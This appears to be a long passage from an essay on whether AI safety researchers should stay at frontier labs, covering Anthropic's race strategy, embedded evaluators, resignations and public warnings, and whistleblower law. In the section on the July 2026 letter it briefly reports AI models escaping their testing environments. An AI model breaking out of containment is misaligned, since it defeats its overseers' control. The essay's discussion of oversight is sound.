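But Carlsmith did not think his decision depended on the answer. By default, an employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing, so someone at a harmful company should expect to do harm, but a particular job can be an exception. He knows safety researchers at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and thinks their work there does good.

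A person's J (the good they do in the job minus the harm) can be positive even when the company's total is negative. This may be true of an alignment researcher who discovers how to catch a deceptive model. It is much less likely for an engineer who makes every training run faster, or a recruiter who hires for the whole company, because they mainly help the company do more of what it already does. So the race argument matters most to staff whose work isn't about safety. A safety researcher could abandon it and still have a good reason to stay, as long as their own work does more good than harm.

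Carlsmith raised several objections to his own move to Anthropic. The company already employed a great many of the people who worry about AI risk, which he said could lead to groupthink, reluctance to criticise the company, and too much dependence on one organisation. Those people might also be more useful spread among governments, nonprofits and other labs. He answered that he had a notably better opportunity to work on Claude's character at Anthropic, and that having like-minded colleagues has benefits. Beyond that, he admitted he was "mostly just biting the bullet" and making the concentration worse.

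That answer is honest but partial. It works for a person with an unusual skill and a job that uses it, but not for the next capable generalist, who adds to the same concentration and could probably be just as useful elsewhere.

Carlsmith also considered the view that people worried about AI should concentrate on restraining AI companies, and should do so from outside because the companies will resist. He agrees that restraint is extremely important. But he thinks the point of a pause is partly to give safety research more time, so somebody has to do that research, and that a lab can help the case for restraint by sharing evidence of danger. He worried that his colleagues and his shares in the company might change his views, and that people would take his move as a broader endorsement than he intended. He wrote the post partly to prevent that misunderstanding.

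Carlsmith thought there might come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it shares freely. He wished he were more confident that it would.

### What rivals copied, and how quickly

If the strategy works, other companies should copy Anthropic's safety measures. The clearest recent case is the use of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the same access as an employee.

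| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 September | Altman promises that OpenAI will match Anthropic's new commitment to embedded evaluators |
| 18 September | Anthropic announces a partnership with Accenture |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that a METR team has started |
| 16 November | OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors |

OpenAI took about nine weeks to go from promising employee-level access to signing agreements, which is quick for something this intrusive. But the copied arrangement gives less access than Altman had pledged, as the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he praised OpenAI's choice of partners.

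It's also unclear how much credit belongs to Anthropic, because OpenAI might have created its programme without a rival's example. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

Anthropic's original arrangement also has gaps. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company gave six METR staff equipment and desks but kept the right to require some redactions. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, so funding seems to be less of an obstacle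 than the evaluators' lack of authority.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Dave Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective because governments can impose serious penalties on banks. METR can publish criticism, but it can't fine Anthropic. A rival that copies the measure lets evaluators scrutinize it but doesn't give anyone the right to stop it.

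Safety frameworks spread more slowly. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A government was again involved, since Britain had asked companies to publish safety policies for its AI summit in November 2023. Imitation can also weaken rules. For example, OpenAI's framework lets the company relax some of its own rules in response to a less careful rival.

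The evidence about recruiting comes mainly from Amodei, who has an obvious interest in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but notes that it could give rivals a false impression of how much a practice matters to applicants. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice because they think they should.

### OpenAI publishes its training loss

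OpenAI provided an example on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released measurements of how well the company's models predict text (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Frontier labs normally guard such measurements closely.

During pretraining, a model learns to assign a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

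Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. For instance, companies could agree on how fast perplexity may fall before they all stop to run more tests. He conceded that publishing gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but judged that the urgency of shared safety measures mattered more.

The measure is crude because two models with the same loss can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, depending on their later training and safeguards. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks it is a much better basis for a speed limit than computing power alone, since labs keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. In the same post, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanks the company for sharing more than Anthropic had.

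Pachocki linked to Amodei's September essay when he mentioned shared safety measures, so Amodei's call seems to have had some effect on him, which counts in favour of the strategy. But the disclosure undermines the idea that one careful company must set the example, because OpenAI made a sacrifice before Anthropic did, without any promise that Anthropic would follow.

### Whether the race slowed down

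OpenAI's figures are also some of the best public evidence about the speed of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, examined 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5. It found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. After the trend changed in February, it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so a model trained on more code might improve faster on it than on other material.

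Amodei gave a similar account in September, saying that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In its separate study at Anthropic, described earlier, METR also attributed most of the speed-up there to AI.

The race therefore sped up when Anthropic had the most influence over it, but that doesn't prove Anthropic was the cause. If AI-assisted research explains most of the acceleration, OpenAI would probably have reached the same point without a careful rival, though perhaps later. The fourth premise depends on how much later, which nobody has measured.

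The deliberate slowdowns of the autumn were short. Besides delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) harshly criticized these measures in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving in fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thought slowing to 85 was a better comparison. If self-improving AI needed six more generations to become overwhelmingly capable, as he supposes, the waiting periods would add up to 84 days.

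Amodei defended the six-week delay as very substantial. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. These gaps support the first premise, because they imply that one company's withdrawal would delay frontier AI by months at most. But they make the third premise harder to defend, because a company that leads by a few months can't spend years making its systems safe and keep its lead.

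Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, concludes from the same gaps that the world needs an international agreement. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the offer of a deal is serious. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and says he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first.

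Karpf noticed that Amodei was asking for a slower race while winning it and preparing to sell shares. A company that is ahead could like a slowdown that keeps every company in its current position. That motive would explain the call for common limits better than it would explain the six-week delay, which Anthropic imposed only on itself.

### Only one company can be the most careful

Nate Soares, writing as So8res, observes that leaders of AI companies regularly say they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than the competition. If each means that their own company is the safest, at most one can be right. When staff at three labs each believe this about their employer, an employee with no other evidence should start by giving their own company a one-in-three chance of being the safest.

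A weaker version of the claim can be true of several companies at once. If five labs differ in how careful they are, each of the four most careful can truthfully say that a less careful one is ready to take its place. But the argument then gives all four a reason to race, and each of them makes the race faster.

The industry's history follows this pattern. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared what would happen if Google led. Amodei and his co-founders later left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, as the Chinese outlet IT之家 recalls in *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026). Each group believed it would be more careful than the leader and became another strong competitor. Karnofsky could answer that the newcomers also brought better habits, and embedded evaluators are some evidence for that.

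In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. He thinks Anthropic looks great to someone who believes AI safety mostly requires competence and good intentions, but much less so to someone who believes the technical problem is harder than that.

### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to work on training Claude to operate computers, and later led a team that built tools for the company's researchers. He was not a safety researcher by the definition used here, so his case for staying depended heavily on the company's case for being at the front. He quit around the end of August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He gives his reasons in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), which he updated on 1 December.

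Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic's founders were sincere, that it hires altruistic people, and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But he worries that if employees think Anthropic will do more good than its competitors, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and a compromise on safety becomes easier to justify when it helps the company stay there. He gradually became disturbed by how strong the case had to be for any decision that risked letting the company fall behind.

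He supports this by describing how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually, he writes, people there came to see progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as desirable. He also says competitive pressure led the company to remove its promise to pause and to reverse its decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which it doesn't keep business customers' data.

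The account of the strategy has some independent support. Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith noted evidence that some early investors had the impression that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier. He thought its reluctance had been genuine, because it had made sacrifices to hold back, but that the reluctance had not lasted.

Zarkesh thinks Anthropic sped up the race by pushing the frontier itself, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI, and helping Chinese developers, who could train their models on Claude's outputs, a technique called distillation. He doesn't estimate the size of any of these effects. The last charge is odd because Anthropic presumably didn't want its outputs copied, but the copying is still a consequence of building the best model.

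Zarkesh's most original argument, which concerns cooperation, is that Anthropic has a standing incentive to think badly of its competitors. The company justifies pushing ahead largely by saying that it can't trust others to lead, and that justification weakens as its staff think better of OpenAI. Individuals have a similar incentive. People who have built their identity around doing good find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful, and a low opinion of Altman makes that thought easier to avoid. Zarkesh says he didn't see how much this had affected his own reasoning until he left.

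If he is right, the people who rely on the second premise are badly placed to check it, even if it is true. An Anthropic employee had made a related point under Carlsmith's post a year earlier. Asked about owning shares, the employee said this hardly affected their decisions, and that a person's social and professional surroundings distort their views far more.

Zarkesh fears the effect on negotiations over a slowdown. He calls OpenAI's publication of its training loss "a true olive branch", though he concedes that the measure is rough and that OpenAI may favour it because it suits the company. But he says any measure will have faults and will suit some companies better than others. Even with evaluators in every building, he says, labs will have to trust one another's good faith in ambiguous cases, and a company convinced that its rivals are untrustworthy will always find a reasonable objection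 to whatever is proposed. According to IT之家, he was dismayed that Amodei's second essay gave OpenAI's disclosure only one sentence.

That essay is the closest Anthropic has come to an answer, though Amodei did not write it as a reply. He says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, and would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He also supports legal limits that would bind Anthropic along with everyone else, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company can't accept any weakening of its position. Zarkesh gives Anthropic a lot of credit for its recent sacrifices, including moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work.

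He thinks Anthropic is extraordinarily well placed to do good if it stops relying on a low opinion of its competitors, and he doesn't ask it to close. He also wants Amodei and Altman to talk to each other more. His views hardened during hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, who have biases of their own. He urges his former colleagues to have the same conversations, which they can do without resigning.

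## Warning the public while still employed

Anthropic's staff can take Zarkesh's advice and talk frankly to people at other labs without resigning. Some lab employees go further and warn the public. Their warnings are supposed to be valuable for three reasons. Current employees know what their company's newest models can do. People tend to believe them because the warnings go against their employer's interests. They can also keep warning the public with up-to-date knowledge, which they would soon lose if they resigned.

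The argument has three premises.

1. Staff may speak freely, without risking their jobs or clearing every sentence with the company.
2. They do speak.
3. People who can act on the warning hear it.

If all three hold, the good a person does in the lab job (J) goes up. But resigning also warns the public. If that warning is heard more widely than anything the same person could say while employed, its value counts as a benefit of leaving, and the argument favours leaving.

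### The night of 8 September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for about three years, the last four months at Anthropic and the rest at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan reported that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger and were racing anyway.

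His warning, the most widely read of the year, was narrower than most headlines suggested. It reported no misconduct and disclosed no secrets. Stanciuc points out that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate given the pressure around it, not fake. The next day he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners.

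Coxon's central claim was that the people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. Outsiders cannot check this, but his colleagues could confirm or deny it.

Evan Hubinger confirmed it in a reply 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, according to the times encoded in X's post IDs. In the reply, he gave his estimate of more than 10 percent, admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet, and wrote that he believed the company "is trying its best".

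Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI systems, posted a thread about five hours after Hubinger. He said he was writing in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly in the next few years, and that more senior employees are more concerned. He added that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour.

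In the posts that the press quoted, neither man explained why he stays. Hubinger's remark that the company is trying its best comes closest, though a person could believe that and still resign. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. This is the race argument, but he described it as the industry's motive and did not offer it as his own. Both men may think somebody has to do the alignment work, but neither said so.

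Coxon suggested that other AI researchers consider using the moment "to call for different conditions", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An employee can do that without leaving, and it goes further than agreeing that the danger is real.

### Who heard which warning

The Associated Press reported that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. Mills gave 115 million views for the main post on the evening of 9 September, and a day later *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Bloomberg figure of 150 million. All three figures probably count views, and one person can account for several. The same reports give no figures for Hubinger or Marks.

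The press paid more attention to Jacob Coxon, who had resigned, than to Hubinger and Marks. The Associated Press's first report, which ran as MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), mentioned neither Hubinger nor Marks. Huamani's version a day later, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), gave them one sentence and did not name them. CBS News also interviewed Coxon on television, in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough* (2026).

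Other outlets treated the current employees' statements as the main news. Nolan observed that dramatic resignations are common in the industry and that this one differed because two current employees publicly confirmed some of what Coxon said. The headline of Welch (2026), *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, went on to mention that current staff agreed. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* led with Hubinger's words and left Coxon out of its summary. It also described the warning as what "his company believes", although the 10 percent figure was Hubinger's own, so employees who speak for themselves can't count on the press to separate their views from their employer's.

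Politicians responded to both. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, credits Coxon with starting the frenzy and describes Hubinger and Marks as echoing him. Within three days dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Their proposals included:

- a human-activated "kill switch" in every AI system, from Representative Ted Lieu, who already had a bipartisan bill
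- a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar
- a bipartisan select committee on AI, from Senator Ruben Gallego

Sanders argued that "the very people building this technology" admit it could threaten humanity's future. Hubinger and Marks were better examples of this than Coxon, who had stopped building it by then.

Much less happened than the number of proposals suggests. The Republican leaders who controlled both chambers showed no sign of urgency, and the House had four working days left before the election. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of the people who make them. Constantin reported that a Pentagon official also rejected the warning, and Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, wrote that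 President Trump had largely dismissed such concerns as fearmongering. By contrast, The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support one bill.

Governments acted on AI that autumn. The United States and China began a dialogue in late September, and six AI companies signed the White House accord in October, according to headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. It is hard to say how much anyone at Anthropic below the chief executive contributed to this. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, say that public attention surged after Coxon's post and that the heads of AI companies then added to it by calling for a slowdown.

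### Whether either warning would have worked alone

Few people outside the field would probably have noticed Hubinger and Marks if Coxon had not resigned. Days earlier, according to Axios, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said that AI was entering a frightening phase that might be hard to control. They were far better known than Hubinger, yet their warning drew no comparable attention. Hubinger also wrote his post as a reply, so he would not have written it that evening without the resignation.

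A resignation doesn't guarantee attention either. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning of a world "in peril". Red Sky Alliance reported that the letter had 1 million views. That may be an early count, but Coxon's post drew at least a hundred times as many, although Coxon was not a safety researcher.

Coxon's post came seven months after Sharma's letter. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) thinks that by September, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and AI's results in mathematics had made the public more receptive to warnings. Coxon's claim also fits in a headline, unlike Sharma's vague letter. He had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, and on the same day Joe Rogan's podcast featured Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher.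 Lambert suspects that Coxon asked advocacy groups to amplify the post, which Lambert considers normal practice, but doubts that anyone foresaw the result.

The colleagues' agreement is another difference, but its effect is impossible to isolate because Hubinger replied before nearly all of Coxon's readers arrived. However, the Associated Press's first report suggests that the resignation could have become a large story by itself, since the AP made it one without mentioning Hubinger.

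People might not have believed Coxon on his own. He had been at Anthropic for four months and did not work on safety. Lambert describes factions in the AI world that tried to discredit Coxon with details of his account and his personal life. If Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, had replied that Coxon was exaggerating, or had said nothing, reporters would have had only one young researcher's account of other people's private fears. Hubinger's reply made it hard to deny that those fears were sincere.

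Lambert accepts that Coxon is sincere and that many lab employees share his views, but considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. He takes AI-caused disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure much more seriously. He also thinks many lab employees, especially at Anthropic, are out of touch because they live in an environment with a kind of religious energy. His explanation implies that working at a lab makes people's forecasts worse.

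How much a second warning should move a reader depends on whether it is independent of the first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the danger is as grave as Coxon says. If a warning like his is three times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, the odds become 3 to 9, or 25 percent. An equally strong warning from Hubinger would bring them to 9 to 9, or 50 percent, if he reached his view independently. But if he would have given the same warning whether or not the danger was real, because everyone around him thinks so, the reader should stay at 25 percent.

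Axios gives the usual reply that these people see models the public hasn't seen, and that it would be reckless to ignore them. But it concedes that the warnings are vague and that nobody outside can validate them. This seriously weakens the case for warning from inside. The posts of 8 September contained beliefs, probabilities and incidents that the companies had already announced, but not the current facts that are supposed to make a serving employee worth listening to. Staff at Anthropic were evidently free to say how worried they were, but presumably not to publish an unreleased model's test results.

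The September warnings reinforced each other. Coxon's resignation drew attention, and Hubinger, who stayed, confirmed that the concerns behind it were real. The value of staying or leaving therefore depends on what colleagues do. Candid researchers may struggle to get the public's attention if none of them ever leaves, and another resignation achieves less if nobody who remains will confirm that the concerns behind it are real.

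### The letter of July 2026

Employees had already issued a collective warning that did not require anyone to quit. In July, more than 1,300 people at frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed an open letter. Nolan says the signers asked for tools to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* covered the letter alongside the discovery that models had broken out of their testing environments.

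The signers made a moderate request. They asked for the means to slow down, which people can support even if they disagree about when to use them. That probably helps explain the number of signatures. Olson had counted only a few hundred safety staff at four labs, so most of the signers were probably not safety researchers.

The letter's effect is unclear. Nolan presents that summer's training pauses as partly a response to this rising concern, though the incidents themselves would have been reason enough. Dario Amodei's September call for common limits and Jakub Pachocki's November proposal for a shared measure of progress both resemble what the signers wanted, but either man could have reached his position without the letter.

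Signing a joint letter is safer for employees than posting alone. A company can fire one employee who speaks alone and describe the reason however it likes, but it can't easily fire a thousand people in the middle of a hiring war. A letter also shows how widespread a view is. But everyone has to agree to the wording, so it is likely to be blander than what Hubinger wrote in a few minutes.

### What staff may say

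Far fewer people were willing to sign public warnings in 2024. OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back shares from former employees who criticised it, and forbade them to mention the restriction. Kokotajlo refused to sign one when he left that April, and believed he was giving up shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After the news outlet Vox exposed the terms in May, OpenAI told former employees it would not enforce them. In July Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

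These terms applied to people who had left, but they also affect the case for staying. Under them, researchers who left had to stay silent or give up a large part of their savings. Once the companies dropped the terms, a researcher could do more good by leaving, so warning the public became a weaker reason to stay.

In June 2024 thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, and the only named signer then employed at a frontier lab was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. They asked companies not to make agreements that forbid criticism over risk; to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body; to support a culture that tolerates open criticism; and not to retaliate against staff who go public after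 other routes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, because it mostly covers illegal conduct and much of what worried them was legal.

Employees have since gained some legal protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, is the most relevant law because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in the state. Protection under this act and older laws depends on what an employee says and to whom.

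| What the employee reports | To whom | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| A suspected breach of the law | A government agency, or a manager who can investigate | California's general whistleblower law, for any employee |
| A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone suitable inside the company | The frontier act, for staff whose job is to assess, manage or address critical safety incidents |
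| Fraud against investors | A federal agency, Congress or a manager | The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, at listed companies |
| A general belief that AI could kill everyone | The public | None written for this purpose |

The frontier act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It also requires the largest developers to give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the company's response to their reports.

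Under these rules, Coxon probably did not count as a protected employee, because he worked on pretraining. Hubinger and Marks may well count, but the act doesn't cover posts on X. A lawyer might invoke California's rule against punishing employees for political activity, but that rule fits a call for legislation better than a remark that one's employer has no plan. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, also concerns reports to officials and managers. It has been before Congress since May 2025 and does not appear to have passed. The fourth request of 2024, protection for people who go public as a last resort, still depends mostly on company goodwill.

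Some companies seem to show more goodwill than others toward employees who speak publicly. Joe Carlsmith showed Anthropic's communications staff his post about joining the company before he published it, though he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He doesn't say whether they asked for changes. Hubinger's reply came so fast that a formal review seems unlikely. OpenAI staff have to consider the dismissal of three safety colleagues before they post anything. A senior researcher whom a company badly wants to keep has more freedom than a new hire, so one frank post from a team leader is limited evidence of what everyone else is free to say.

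### Candour as marketing

Huamani reports that sceptics have long suspected AI companies of talking about extinction to make their products sound all-powerful. Axios adds the suspicion that Anthropic and OpenAI hope to raise their valuations and attract regulation that only large incumbents could afford to meet. If the sceptics are right, an employee who warns the public is helping to promote the company.

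The charge of marketing is more convincing against some statements than others. "Our models will soon be able to do anything" could help to sell shares, but it is much harder to see what a company gains when its head of alignment science makes an admission like Hubinger's. The Information reported that the warning might complicate Anthropic's share sale. Coxon denied that his own post was a marketing stunt, and his finances support his denial. He gave up his Anthropic shares, and Mills notes that he still holds shares in OpenAI, which he accused, along with Anthropic, of gambling with people's lives.

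The more difficult objection is that these warnings can reassure the public. When a researcher says there is a better than one in ten chance that his industry kills everyone, but keeps working in it, people may reasonably conclude that he doesn't quite mean it or that capable people are handling the problem. Hubinger's remark about Anthropic trying its best makes the second conclusion easier to reach. His frankness can even improve the company's reputation, since an employer that tolerates such remarks looks honest.

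A defender can reply that silence would reassure people more. Before September, someone who saw Anthropic's safety staff going to work every day had less reason to suspect how frightened some of them were. That seems right, and it shows that Hubinger did better to speak than to stay quiet, but not that he did better to stay than to leave. His failure to explain why he stayed matters here, because readers had to guess why someone with his estimate would remain, and the comforting guesses were the easiest to make. In another sentence or two, he could have given them something to check by saying what he expected to achieve at Anthropic and what would make him resign.

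## The objection that staying means taking part in the harm

Hubinger put the chance of human extinction above 10 percent and kept working in the industry that might cause it. Critics raise two objections that apply whatever a researcher's reason for staying. The first is that safety work makes models easier to sell and so speeds up the AI race. The second is that nobody should help build something that may kill everyone, even if somebody else would build it instead.

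Better evidence could in principle settle the argument about speed, but not the argument about conduct.

### How safety work can speed up the race

A company can't easily sell a model that ignores instructions or deletes its customers' files. When safety researchers learn how to train these faults away, the company can launch sooner and put the revenue toward chips for training its next model. Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, gave this as one of several reasons against taking safety jobs at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. He added that research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them, and that managers can move a safety researcher to product work and fire anyone who refuses.

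The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. Researchers worried about alignment, including Paul Christiano, helped pioneer it. It then helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for.

*Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) defends taking safety jobs but describes the objection fairly. Critics think that today's alignment methods probably won't work on superintelligence, but that companies need them to launch their next models. In the critics' view, the methods therefore speed up the labs without solving the most important problem, and may prevent the smaller accidents that could frighten governments into a pause. Defenders reply that researchers are learning a lot about alignment that might carry over to superintelligence. At the least, they say,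 the methods let people safely use an AI a generation or two more advanced than they otherwise could, and that AI could help with the harder research.

A small calculation shows what the two sides would have to agree on. Let s be the amount by which a person's safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe, m the number of months by which it brings dangerous systems forward, and v the amount by which each month of delay would have lowered the risk. Leaving aside what a successor would do and what else the person could do, staying helps only if

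s > m × v

Suppose a team's work lowers the risk by 0.3 percentage points but also makes dangerous systems arrive half a month sooner. If a month of delay lowers the risk by 0.2 points, the speed-up adds 0.1 points, and the team has lowered the risk by 0.2 points overall. If a month of delay lowers the risk by 1 point, the speed-up adds 0.5 points, and the same work has raised the risk by 0.2 points overall.

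The team breaks even when v equals s divided by m, which here is 0.6 points a month. A junior member of a team of thirty might be responsible for a thirtieth of s and a thirtieth of m, which leaves the ratio unchanged. So a researcher can't answer the objection by saying that one person speeds things up very little, unless they also accept that one person makes things only a little safer.

Someone inside a lab could make a rough guess at m by asking how long a launch would have waited for a fix. Estimating s is much harder, but it is still a question about the work. Nobody knows v, the value of a month, because it depends on what everyone else would do with the time. A month might be worth a great deal if governments used it to negotiate a treaty, or nothing if every company just waited for more chips.

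Ellen quoted career advice from 80,000 Hours suggesting that delaying powerful AI might even do harm, because the supply of computing power would grow in the meantime and AI might then advance faster and more dangerously. He doubted this, since the supply grows largely because AI companies buy so many chips. 80,000 Hours replied that it disagreed with his overall conclusion, and that a job at a lab, even outside safety, could be the best step for some of its readers.

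The objection is also stronger for some safety jobs than for others, and strongest for people who fix faults that customers complain about. For people whose test results stop a launch, m can be negative. The tests that led OpenAI to cancel Astra 6.1 kept a product off the market, though the company could use the same results to build a better one. Close competition between companies also limits m. If a rival is three weeks from launching an equally capable model, a fix that gets this company's model out early is unlikely to advance the whole field by more than three weeks, unless it also makes the rival hurry.

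### Helping to build something that may kill everyone

A software engineer who blogs as Antonin (2026) expressed the conduct objection in his title, *Good people refuse to do bad things*. He compares Jacob Coxon with a Facebook employee who had to decide what to do after seeing the company's own research on how Instagram affected teenage girls.

The AI case is harder than the Facebook case because Facebook's research described harm that was already happening, while a pretraining researcher adds to the chance of a harm that may never come. People build aircraft and run virus laboratories knowing that these could kill someone, so the principle needs a level of risk above which taking part is wrong. Any plausible level would be far below Hubinger's 10 percent, but a researcher who believes the chance is one in a million could accept the principle and keep the job.

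The words "even if somebody else would" also matter. A driver who refuses to take part in a bank robbery has done the right thing even if the gang has another driver waiting. People who hold the principle think of AI in the same way, so the replacement argument doesn't persuade them. Someone who judges actions only by their results will find this self-indulgent, since the bank loses the same money either way.

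How much the principle forbids depends on what a person does at the company.

The objection applies most clearly to capabilities work. A person who makes training runs more effective is directly building the technology, and under the principle they should stop if it is likely enough to kill everyone, as Coxon did. An Anthropic employee who stayed in capabilities work gave an unusually candid defence in the comments on *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025), a LessWrong forum post. The employee called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and thought that stopping all progress in AI capabilities for a few decades would be a substantial improvement. They still judged their own work probably good on balance because they thought it was valuable for Anthropic in particular to have more influence, though they counted the acceleration as a downside.

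That argument is about results and doesn't answer someone who thinks the work is wrong in itself. But the employee also said they would probably quit if large numbers of people at other labs felt the same way. They stayed because they didn't believe enough people elsewhere were making decisions as they did.

Safety work is a less clear case, because the researcher is trying to reduce the danger. One test is whether the company would launch the model without the work. If it would, a researcher who builds a monitor is like a mechanic who fits brakes to a car that someone will drive regardless. If the company could not launch without the monitor, the researcher has helped make the launch possible. This is awkward for safety staff, because the more essential they say their work is to a launch, the more responsible they are for it.

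Carlsmith defended safety staff at institutions he considers more likely than Anthropic to do harm. He thought their work had good results and was also right "deontologically", meaning by the moral rules that limit what a person may do regardless of the results. He had a similar intuition about researchers at Anthropic, naming Hubinger and Ethan Perez. He acknowledged that the ethics can get complicated, and he was about to take such a job himself. Still, many people would share his intuition about, say, a safety inspector at a careless chemical plant.

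Researchers can also contribute to a lab by lending it their name, even if they write no code. Carlsmith tried to limit this contribution by writing that he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic, that he would plausibly push harder for regulation than the company did, and that he did not endorse everything it had done or said. But he admitted that his choice carried some information, because he felt more comfortable going to Anthropic than he would have going to some of its competitors.

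Before he started, he also settled the rules for speaking publicly. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there. He can write freely about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He would not feel obliged to defend the company, or to criticise it every time he disagreed.

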